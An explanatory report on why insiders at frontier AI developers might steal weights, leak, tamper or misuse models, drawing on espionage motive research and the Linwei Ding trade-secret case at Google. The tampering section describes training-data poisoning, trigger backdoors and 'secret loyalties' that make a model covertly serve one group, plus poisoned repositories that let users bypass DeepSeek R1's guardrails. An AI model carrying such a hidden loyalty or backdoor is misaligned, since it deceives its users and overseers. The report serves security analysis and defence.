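# Money, ideology, coercion and ego as insider motives at frontier AI developers

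## The four motives and what an insider at an AI developer could do

Intelligence officers sort the reasons people betray an employer or a country into four categories: money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE). Officers who recruit spies learn the list as a guide to whom they might approach, and those who catch spies can use it to work out which colleague a rival service might be approaching.

The scheme has more recently been applied to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Training a model costs a great deal, but copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training, costs little, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An insider is an employee or contractor who deliberately misuses authorised access. This excludes accidents, such as an engineer leaving a laptop on a train.

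### MICE, letter by letter

Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace the acronym MICE in print to *On the Wrong Side*, the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. They suspect that the idea was already in circulation, which seems likely because it is little more than common sense. By 2013 it was standard in the CIA. That year, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Randy Burkett wrote that the average case officer (an officer who recruits and runs spies) would answer the question "Why do people spy?" with the four words, and would think of money first. American recruiters in the Second World War had learned nearly the opposite, and their list of instructions ended with an order, in capitals, not to try to buy people.

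The money motive includes both greed and need, such as a relative's medical bills or a child's schooling. The usual example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell information for $50,000 because he wanted to avoid bankruptcy. He had made an estimated $2.7 million by the time he was arrested in 1994.

An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no pay beyond her government salary. Charney and Irvin caution that people who say they acted from conviction may have been moved by the belief, or may have used it to justify something that already attracted them for other reasons.

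The C in MICE can stand for coercion or compromise, the two parts of blackmail. Compromise is usually something the victim has done and needs to keep secret, and coercion is the threat that exploits it. In a "honey trap", a foreign service sends someone to seduce the target, which creates the compromise, and then coerces the target by threatening exposure. Either can also occur without the other. Burkett describes people who make a mistake and come to believe that only a foreign service can save them from punishment, so nobody needs to threaten them. Charney and Irvin extend the C to include torture, which requires no guilty secret. Neither Burkett nor Charney and Irvin rate the method highly. An agent under threat does just enough to avoid punishment and looks for a way out, and CIA training discourages officers from recruiting this way.

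Ego is the vaguest of the four motives. Levchenko used it to mean a taste for challenge, adventure and excitement. Burkett reads it as ego or excitement, thinks ego is much more common, and includes revenge, as with an officer passed over for promotion or a diplomat with a grievance. In 1992 researchers at the Pentagon's Personnel Security Research Center divided the category into disgruntlement or revenge, ingratiation (the wish to please somebody), and thrills or self-importance. The division is useful because an angry employee and a thrill-seeker give different warning signs. Charney and Irvin say that everything in MICE except coercion might come under ego, since money and beliefs both support a person's self-esteem. If so, "ego" alone explains very little, and anyone who gives it as the motive in a case still has to say which kind.

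People also tend to have several motives at once. *All About MICE*, a short guide from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, extends the scheme to private companies. It gives the case of Matthew Lange, a disgruntled former employee of the aircraft manufacturer RAPCO who offered the company's trade secrets to third parties. The guide describes his motives as probably money and ego.

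### Burkett's alternative

Burkett thinks that MICE has outlived its usefulness. His complaint is a practical one: an officer who has learned to look for weaknesses will look for weaknesses, and will end up treating a committed agent as hired help. He returns to Ames to show what gets lost. Ames had intended a single sale. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the embassy, paid him the $50,000 and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his safety, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who inside the KGB might inform the CIA about him. Ames took out a notepad and wrote down the names of virtually every CIA asset in the Soviet Union. Money explains why Ames came to the embassy. It does rather less to explain the list. (The story comes from Cherkashin's own memoir, and he had every reason to make himself look skilful.)

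Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, which stands for six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in a 1984 book. Reciprocation is the sense that one must repay a favour, so a recruiter begins with a small one, such as help with a visa. Authority comes from appearing to have the backing of a powerful organisation. Scarcity means presenting the offer as a chance that will soon pass. Commitment and consistency work in steps. A person who has handed over something trivial, classically the internal telephone directory, will find it easier to hand over something that matters, because refusing would be inconsistent with what he did before. Liking is personal affection, and a good recruiter aims to become the one person who truly understands the agent. Social proof is the reassurance that others have done the same and come through it.

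MICE lists motives a person might have, while RASCLS lists ways someone else can influence that person, whatever their motives. A recruiter can do a favour for someone in debt or for someone who believes in the cause. Burkett's criticism is therefore strong against MICE as a manual for recruiters but much weaker against it as a way of classifying motives afterwards. RASCLS also applies only when there is a recruiter, and an engineer who copies files to found his own start-up or leaks documents in anger may never have met one.

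Charney and Irvin object to MICE on other grounds. They argue that the categories are too general to predict who will spy and are not based on research, and that an investigator using them may be tempted to leave out facts until "Ames was greedy" seems a full explanation. These objections are fair, but investigators can still make modest use of MICE as a checklist, to remember to ask about the remaining motives when the first one looks obvious.

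### Four things an insider could do

The first thing an insider could do is steal the model's weights. Few people at a developer should be able to do this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to what developers should tell regulators, separates the ability to send queries to a model from the ability to fine-tune it (train it further) and from access to the weights themselves, including those of retired but still capable models. Someone with access to the weights can try to copy the whole product, and whoever receives the copy can train away its safety measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and attract everyone from amateur hackers to states. Running a large model at scale takes many chips, so rival companies and governments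 stand to gain more from the weights than a lone thief does.

Algorithmic secrets are much easier to steal than model weights. They are unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models efficiently, and researchers need access to the relevant code, documents and meetings to do their jobs. Researchers also remember some of this knowledge, and server controls can't stop them from taking it with them. The buyer has to be an organisation with its own chips and researchers, because it must still train a model using the secrets. For such a buyer, the secrets may stay useful longer than stolen weights, which go out of date as better models appear, because the know-how also helps in building the next model.

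An insider might instead disclose information to the public. This again requires only ordinary access, such as to a memo, a chat log or meeting notes. Because the press, regulators and competitors all learn the information at the same time, the insider has nothing left to sell, so ideology or a grievance is probably a more common motive than money. An employee who reports a danger through a legally protected channel is not misusing access, but people will disagree about whether particular disclosures count as misuse.

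Finally, an insider could tamper with the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The crudest subversion is a political slant, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The most advanced form is a sophisticated secret loyalty. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. In the sophisticated form, the model needs no trigger and works towards the goals of that person or group in any situation.

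Tampering, unlike theft, requires the ability to change what goes into a model. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route, whether in pre-training or in later stages of training. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. An outsider can also poison training data. A security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text into public code repositories on which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then trained, and the text let users get around the model's safety guardrails. An insider's advantage would be knowing which data the company's filters let through and having access to training material that never appears on the open internet.

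A model's secret loyalty could be to a foreign government or to someone within the company who wants power, including its leader. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of writing lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for anyone, but might acquire these in the near future. Developers release new models every few months, so this judgement will soon be out of date.

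Delaney and colleagues also list misuse, in which an employee could use an internal model to mount a large cyberattack or to help develop a biological weapon, without taking the model out of the company or altering it. Some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

### The argument from trusted staff

Developers use their best models in-house before anyone else sees them. Delaney and colleagues report that GPT-4 spent roughly six months inside OpenAI, and that Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. This may seem to carry little risk, because the users are people the company has chosen, vetted and come to trust.

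Delaney and colleagues analyse the danger in terms of means, motive and opportunity. An unreleased model can give staff unusual means, and their jobs give some of them the opportunity, so this reassurance amounts to a claim that the motive is absent. Delaney and colleagues partly accept this claim. They count thorough vetting, a low number of people flagged for concern and strong deterrents as evidence that internal use is safe. But they also hold that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

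Motive alone could support the claim only if each of the four MICE motives were missing, or too weak to act on, in every person with dangerous access for as long as the access lasts. A clean record at hiring cannot establish that. According to Charney and Irvin, Project Slammer, a US government study that began with interviews of 30 imprisoned spies, found that spies usually do not consider espionage until after they are in a position of trust. The sample consisted of people in government service who were caught and agreed to talk, so the finding may not apply exactly to a technology company. But in either setting, a background check covers only the debts and friendships a candidate has at the time, and a divorce or lost promotion might come three years later.

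"Staff" also includes people who work for contractors. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it to selected partners. According to Euronews (2026), citing Bloomberg, the group belonged to a Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased models, and had been using Mythos regularly. SiliconANGLE (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that the group used the credentials of a forum member who works for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, together with details from a data breach at the recruiting and training start-up Mercor. Anthropic said that it was investigating, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the vendor's environment. Neither account mentions a theft of weights. If the reporting is right, the person with access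 was an enthusiast employed by another firm, and the closest motive is the E in MICE, in Levchenko's original sense of excitement. That is a guess from press reports, and no court or published investigation has confirmed it.

### How specialists rate the threat

Papers from 2026 take insiders seriously but differ in how much priority they give them. Delaney and colleagues see two main ways internal models could lead to disaster, through insiders or through a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. They point out that leading developers admit they have no adequate defence against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a state's intelligence service. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report placed such people outside the scope of ASL-3, the company's security standard. Banerjee and Aarne name insiders as one of four groups who might tamper with a model, alongside states, terrorist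 organisations and AI agents with their own goals.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat different view. It draws on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. The paper also covers personnel vetting, which did not make the top ten by importance. This may not mean that the experts were unconcerned about insiders, since they were ranking projects and a person can fear insiders a good deal while doubting that more vetting would stop them. Two projects in the top ten, hardware that protects weights while a model is running and a tamper-resistant module to hold them, could hamper an insider with any motive, as well as a hacker. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper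 discloses this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias because of it.

Hard evidence on insiders may stay scarce. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report on their insider defences in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description would help the next insider.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The picture has since become less clear because of two intrusions at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and at first it found no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. A second intrusion followed on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider. In November the company confirmed unauthorised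 access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *警惕AI資安風險*. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, describes the models as "partially created" and links them to the first breach.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed that first breach on a well-known criminal group with financial motives. 林 links the incident to a trade in stolen access to language models, where fraudulent usage can cost a victim up to $100,000 in a day. If such a market exists, an insider who wants money could sell a working login without accessing the model weights.

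The December 2025 statement now needs qualification because a company has confirmed that intruders reached model weights, although access does not prove copying. The weights were incomplete and belonged to customers of a hosting firm. None of the three accounts points to an insider or describes the loss of a complete frontier model.

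## What the records of convicted spies show about motive

Too few insider cases at AI developers are public to count how often each motive occurs. Most counts of insider motives cover espionage cases, and the main one comes from the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Pentagon founded the centre in 1986, after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker.

PERSEREC's first study of American spies, in 1992, covered 117 people. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), the fourth study, covers 209, all of them US citizens. It includes some who were not convicted of espionage because they defected or died before trial, received immunity, or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, as long as there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

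### How Herbig counted motives

Several coders followed a detailed codebook and worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts, without interviewing the spies. When a spy seemed to have more than one motive, the coders ranked the motives as primary, secondary or tertiary, which Herbig calls a subjective judgement.

She divides ego as the centre did earlier, but counts recognition separately from thrills. Her closest category to ideology is "divided loyalties", a commitment to another country or cause that a citizen puts before the United States. It covers both a convinced communist and someone who wants to help the country of his birth, though they may have little else in common.

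The table shows how many people had each motive as their only or primary one. The last column counts everyone for whom the motive played any part, so its entries add up to more than 209.

| Motive | Strongest, 1947–79 (68 people) | Strongest, 1980–89 (74 people) | Strongest, 1990–2015 (67 people) | Strongest, all 209 | Any part, all 209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) | 136 (65%) |
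| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) | 65 (31%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) | 59 (28%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 (9%) | 40 (19%) |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) | 11 (5%) |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 25 (12%) |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (1%) | 27 (13%) |

Money was the strongest motive for just under half of the 209 people, but the only motive for about a quarter (53). Just over half (109, or 52%) had several motives, and that share rose from 35% in the first period to 67% in the last. Spies' motives may really have changed, or the coders may have had fuller accounts of the later cases.

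Money was the strongest motive in 44% of cases in the first period, 63% in the 1980s and 37% after that. Divided loyalties fell from 22% to 18%, then rose to 35%, almost level with money. Disgruntlement showed no clear trend as the strongest motive (17%, 7%, 15%), and it was more often a secondary motive than the strongest one.

Coercion had almost vanished by the 1980s. Herbig attributes this to recruiters no longer being able to rely on threats to relatives behind the Iron Curtain or threats to reveal that someone was homosexual. The decline was specific to the period and the country, and an employee with family within reach of a hostile government could still face threats against them.

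Money became less dominant after 1990, but it was still a recorded motive for 37 of the 67 people (55%) who began spying after that year. Herbig's summary lists money as a motive "for 28%" of them, but that figure is money's share of the 134 motives recorded for the group.

### How firm is the shift from money to loyalty?

Herbig offers three reasons for the rise in divided loyalties. Travel and the internet make it easier to keep up foreign ties, and more people with such ties hold sensitive jobs. The third reason is that she broadened her definition of espionage to include leaks, economic espionage, export violations and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, made up 94% and 95% of cases in the first two periods and 78% in the last. Some of the shift in motive may therefore come from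 the broader definition, since people who leak to newspapers usually aren't selling anything.

The numbers are also small enough that a few dozen new cases can change which motive ranks first. In the previous edition, ideology or allegiance was the sole or primary motive for 17 of the 37 people who had spied since 1990, and money for only 10 (Washington Times, 2008). The 2017 edition counted 67 people since 1990, with 24 for divided loyalties and 25 for money. Herbig was right to caution the newspaper in 2008 that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend.

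Newspapers and magazines have sometimes exaggerated the contrast between periods. Washingtonian reported that 74% of spies in the 1980s acted solely for money. Herbig later counted 26 out of 74, or 35%. The magazine's figure probably excludes everyone with more than one motive, since excluding them from Herbig's count gives a similar result (26 of 34, or 76%).

### Why other studies get different answers

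A second PERSEREC team, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), studied a different group in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*: 83 people who had taken Defense Department material without permission, whether or not they passed it on. All were arrested after November 1985 and pleaded guilty or were convicted by the end of 2017. The team identified at least one motive for 79 of them, and money was a motive for 40 of those 79 (51%). Ideology came next with 25, followed by revenge and career advancement with 13 each.

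Jaros and colleagues treated ideology and divided loyalty as separate categories. Their example of ideology is Thomas Drake, who disclosed information because he opposed domestic surveillance. Their example of divided loyalty is Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who said he wanted to help China and had never meant to hurt the United States. Only nine people had divided loyalty as a motive by this definition, and that count is not comparable with Herbig's 65, which measures something different.

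In Britain, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) built its own collection of insider cases, and it counted more than spies as insiders. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* lists fraud, sabotage and illegal lookups of records alongside the theft of sensitive information. CPNI's *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021) gives financial gain as the most common primary motivation, and adds that insiders commonly have more than one. This agrees with PERSEREC, but the support is weaker than it looks because including fraud, a crime people commit for money, skews the collection toward financial motives.

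Project Slammer interviewed imprisoned spies and found that they usually got the idea of spying after they had gained a position of trust. A table of motives leaves out this timing. Jaros and colleagues found something similar in public records. For 74 of the 83 people they studied, they found no evidence that the person took the job in order to steal.

Interviews also tend to make money look less like the underlying motive. Herbig quotes later interviews in which Aldrich Ames said he spied for the money, but wanted it because it meant he was not a failure. A researcher coding the case would record his motive as "money", while a psychologist might record it as "ego". The psychologist has richer material, but it comes from a prisoner who has had years to think about how he would like to appear. For this reason, Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, but concedes that for some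 people only the later justification is available.

The motives a study finds depend at least as much on the kind of act it examines as on its method. In a 2004 study of insiders in financial services, 81% were after financial gain, according to CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004). In attacks on critical infrastructure, the most frequent motive was revenge, usually after something had gone wrong at work, as Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of its whistleblowers appeared to have acted partly on moral grounds, but cautions that this result should invite scepticism. For an AI developer, this suggests asking about motive separately for each act, since someone who sells algorithmic secrets may have little in common with someone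 who sabotages a training run.

Motives also vary with how the insider began spying. In American espionage cases, disgruntlement and revenge are far more common among volunteers than among recruits, and people who came in through relatives or friends most often acted to please someone. About 60% of Herbig's post-1990 group volunteered. In the collection of Jaros and colleagues, 28 of the 83 dealt at some point with an undercover agent or informant. If the agent offered cash, the record is likely to include money as a motive, whatever the person's original motive was.

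### Carrying the figures over to AI staff

All of these collections contain only people who came to someone's attention. The number who did not is unknown, but an experiment by the research organisation MITRE suggests that colleagues and targets often stay silent. Researchers sent employees three increasingly blatant messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* puts the reporting rate for insider-threat incidents at no more than 39%.

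Some kinds of insider are probably more likely to be caught than others, which would skew the percentages. Payments leave bank records, and neighbours notice a new car, so money may be over-represented as a motive among those caught. An unpaid spy such as Ana Montes leaves no such trail. But the evidence for this bias is thin, since Jaros and colleagues found unexplained affluence in only eight of their 83 cases.

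Records of company cases are also incomplete because employers can settle. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) draws on publicly documented incidents, mostly from federal criminal courts, and leaves out those that ended in dismissal or an out-of-court settlement. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* describes a case of deleted files in which a city employee resigned under an agreement with officials and faced no criminal charges. A developer might also let someone go quietly to protect its reputation or keep its secrets out of court. The cases that reach court may be the ones that involved a foreign buyer or a rival, which would make money and loyalty look like more common motives than they are.

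The motive on record also depends on who described it, and honest accounts of the same case can differ. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose national defence information to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who passed it to China. Kuo paid for Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there, and raised the prospect of a partnership in a defence consulting firm. Herbig puts money first among Bergersen's motives, then a wish to please a generous friend and, perhaps just as important, the career he expected. Bergersen denied that money was the motive and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. He also believed that the information was going to Taiwan.

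Jaros and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to private firms. Of the people they studied, 44 were serving in the military when they began spying, 18 were federal employees and 12 worked for government contractors. Only three held private-sector jobs unconnected with government contracts.

One reason for the warning is that the sums were small. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later returned to government work, received $800 to $1,500 for each of 30 papers he wrote between 1997 and 2008, or at most $45,000 over 11 years. Kuo passed the papers to his Chinese contact. A jury convicted Fondren of unlawfully communicating classified information to a foreign agent and of lying to the FBI. Few senior AI researchers would risk prison for that amount. Money could still motivate them, because a rival company or a state could offer far more for something worth more, and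 people compare their pay with that of their peers.

The comparison is also limited because PERSEREC counts only Americans, while AI developers recruit from many countries. Yu Xin Kang, the Chinese national who carried Kuo's documents to Beijing, therefore appears in Herbig's account of the case but not in her totals. "Divided loyalties" also implies a prior duty to the United States, which an engineer on a work visa may not feel, even if he has contractual duties to his employer.

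The variety of motives and how often they mix apply best to AI developers, but the percentages apply poorly. The rise of recognition as a motive may be a useful hint. It played a part for two people in the first period and 18 in the last, and Herbig understands it as ambition for a better job or more influence. An ambitious AI researcher would fit that description more easily than that of a service member in debt.

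### What the share of spies who wanted money cannot tell an employer

*What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024) states the common intuition that an insider in debt might justify the offence by the need to pay bills, and about half of spies acted mainly for money. This is not enough to show that an indebted employee is a serious risk, because the risk also depends on the base rate, which is how common spying is among all employees, whether or not they are in debt.

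Suppose that 10,000 people at AI developers have sensitive access and that ten of them will betray it. Five of the ten will act for money, in line with Herbig's proportion. Suppose too that 1,000 of the 10,000 are in serious debt, including three of the ten insiders. (Apart from the proportion who act for money, these numbers are invented.)

An indebted employee then has a 3 in 1,000 (0.3%) chance of becoming an insider, compared with 7 in 9,000 (about 0.08%) for everyone else. Indebted employees are therefore roughly four times as likely to become insiders. But if the company revoked access for all 1,000 of them, it would shut out 997 people who would never have done anything wrong, and seven of the ten insiders would still have access.

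If instead only one of the ten insiders were in debt, an indebted employee's chance of being one of the ten would be 1 in 1,000. For everyone else it would be 9 in 9,000, which is the same. Debt would then be useless as a warning sign, even though five of the ten would still be acting for money.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning one conditional probability into another, shows why:

P(insider, given debt) = P(debt, given insider) × P(insider) ÷ P(debt)

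In the first version, this is 0.3 × 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.003. To estimate the risk from debt, an employer needs to know how common debt is among insiders and among staff in general, and how common insiders are. The formula does not use the share of insiders who acted for money.

The second version may be closer to the truth. Jaros and colleagues found that nine of their 83 people, or 11%, had been unable or unwilling to pay their debts, and only 21 showed any of the financial warning signs that security-clearance investigators look for. They concluded that the motive was greed, with little sign of debt behind it. They relied on public sources and so probably missed some debts, but far more of the 83 wanted money than were known to owe it.

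The PERSEREC studies cannot provide the other two numbers because they have no comparison group of people who had the same access and stayed honest. Without one, even a trait shared by every offender can mislead. All 83 people in Jaros and colleagues' study had broken rules on handling protected information, but taking the material was itself the violation, so the rule-breaking could hardly have warned anyone beforehand. Irvin argues more generally that if money or ideology were enough to turn someone into a spy, anyone with access would be susceptible, yet espionage is extremely rare.

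The same reasoning applies to foreign ties and high pay. Forty-four of the 83 had foreign contacts that could have exposed them to pressure or inducement, a much larger share than had debts. But if half of a developer's honest staff also have relatives or friends abroad, the security team could infer almost nothing about any one employee from such ties. Similarly, if 95% of the people with access to a company's secrets are well paid, about 95% of those who steal them will be well paid too, even if salary has no influence on who steals.

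## Money and ambition in the Linwei Ding case at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google from May 2019 until the end of 2023, copied more than a thousand of its confidential files while looking for a bigger role in China. His trial in January 2026 made his private messages, pitch slides and computer logs public, so his motives are easier to examine than those of a spy known only from a database entry. A San Francisco jury convicted him of trade-secret theft, which means taking a company's valuable confidential information for someone else's economic benefit. It also convicted him of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions, and the government is appealing.

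### The job search and the first uploads

Ding moved from China to California at 23, earned a master's degree and worked for two chip-design companies before joining Google. He kept notes on his work laptop from his first day there. According to The Wire China's trial coverage, one summarised a self-help book, but many contained text and screenshots from Google's internal website.

In August 2020 Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, Julian Li, who put him in touch with six companies between 2021 and early 2022, but little came of these introductions. Meituan, one of the six, thought he had too little research experience with GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train many AI models. Another worried that someone used to Google's in-house systems might struggle elsewhere. Li then introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up, Rongshu Lianzhi, and the two men spoke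 by video in May 2022.

On 21 May 2022 Ding converted 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he last uploaded files to that account on 2 May 2023. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They alleged that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

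Copying files through the notes application made them harder to detect. A member of Google's security team testified that pasting removed the author identifiers and folder names that Google's monitoring software relies on. This does not prove Ding chose the method to avoid detection, since he had been pasting documents into his notes for three years before he uploaded any.

### From Rongshu to his own company

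In June 2022 Yuan offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding accepted but kept his job at Google and never told Google about Rongshu.

In August Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until he was in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. He therefore knew the documents were restricted, and he had already uploaded hundreds of them.

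Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022 and joined investor meetings for Rongshu. OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was there, and he and Yuan began planning a computing platform that could train large language models. They sought $5 million to $8 million. In April 2023, they pitched the platform to three prominent investment firms. All three declined, one because it wanted more technical detail. Ding resigned from Rongshu later that month.

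By 30 May Ding was acting as chief executive of his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, although he did not incorporate it until October. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, software that divides the work of training a model among thousands of chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that normally invests $300,000 in a start-up for a 7% stake.

Prosecutors said Ding cheated on his application to MiraclePlus. The application asked for a product demonstration, and they alleged that he sent a video of himself explaining technology that Google had built. As a reference, he named a Google vice-president he had never met and gave an email address that prosecutors said he had set up himself. An intern at MiraclePlus wrote to the address to arrange a phone call, and Ding downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the call was due. It is unclear whether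 the call took place.

MiraclePlus accepted him, and on 24 November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. One slide described Ding as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. Five days later, he circulated a company document that referred to Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Zhisuan also sought state money and customers. Ding reported that a manager at Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, had offered to co-invest 10 million yuan if the founder of MiraclePlus took part. His slides listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, as a prospective customer. Around the start of December he applied to a Shanghai government talent programme that offers money and other support to people who bring expertise from abroad. In the application he wrote that he would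 help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so Google's security staff suspected he might be planning to poach colleagues. An investigator called him by video on 8 December, at one in the morning in China. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

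On 4, 6 and 8 December an intern had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in California, at his request, to make it look as though he was at work. She testified that he had not told her he was raising money in China, and that colleagues often scanned one another's badges after Google began requiring people to return to the office. The indictment describes an automatic alert for employees whose badge and network connection are in different places. According to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch.

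Ding resigned on 26 December and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google learned of his Beijing presentation from an outside tip. It suspended his access and searched its logs, where it found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January.

### What the files covered

The indictment sorts the alleged trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover the TPU, a chip Google designs for AI work: its internal specifications, the design of the machines that contain it, and the software that runs them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two cover the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software.

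None of the seven categories consists of model weights, and Ding's method and business plan help explain why. He was pasting text and screenshots into a notes application, which would not work for the enormous files that hold a large model's weights. He also wanted to sell a platform on which customers could train their own models, and he could not have learned how to build one from a copy of a Google model. The files were closer to algorithmic secrets, but also included a good deal of hardware design.

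The usefulness of the files to anyone outside Google is disputed. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them to his personal account. But he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

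Zhisuan had at most three employees besides Ding and could hardly have manufactured a Google chip. Google's documents, like its engineers, may also depend on Google's systems to be useful. But designs can save a competitor from expensive mistakes even if it never copies the whole system, so the files could still have had value despite the defence witness's point.

### Money or ego?

Nobody appears to have paid Ding for any files. He stood to gain a salary, stock and a senior title at Rongshu, and a founder's stake at Zhisuan. On MiraclePlus's standard terms, Zhisuan would have been worth about $4.3 million on paper ($300,000 divided by 0.07). Ding could have turned his share into cash only by making the company succeed.

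Money and ego are hard to separate in Ding's case, because a founder's high reputation attracts investors, who make his shares more valuable. His boast about fewer than ten people in the world is therefore weak evidence of vanity, since founders write such things on slides to raise money. A private message is somewhat better evidence. When a colleague posted a photograph of the team on a train, Ding replied that such pictures would become historical, like those of Google or Apple. He may have been joking, but the reply suggests that he had fame in mind.

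The rejections suggest that Ding also wanted recognition. He was a mid-level engineer, and several companies had declined to hire him before Yuan offered to make him an executive, so he would fit Herbig's category of recognition well. Money remains a plausible motive too, since he negotiated with investors for months and would not have needed a seed round just to get a title.

At trial, the prosecution told the jury that Ding wanted more from his career and stole to become rich, to make his company succeed and to help organisations controlled by the Chinese government. The defence said that he had kept personal notes to remember his work and, like many people in Silicon Valley, had prepared to start a company before leaving his employer. In its closing argument, the defence said that no evidence showed he intended to use the documents for his start-up or for China, according to Bloomberg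 Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Ding told FBI agents that he took confidential notes "only for my career" and had not tried to sell them. The judge excluded the interview because the agents had not read him his rights, so the jury never heard this explanation. The remark was self-serving, but it is consistent with the three years of note-taking before the first upload.

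The evidence for ideology is weaker. Ding wrote about helping China in an application for Chinese government support, where any applicant would have reason to write something similar, though he may also have meant it. The record contains no evidence that Ding was coerced or that Li was anything other than an ordinary job recruiter.

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) offers another way to describe the case. Its analysis of 48 cases for Carnegie Mellon's CERT Program found two main patterns. An "entitled independent" feels that the work belongs to him, acts mostly alone, and takes material to a new job or his own business. An "ambitious leader" recruits other insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as building a competing product.

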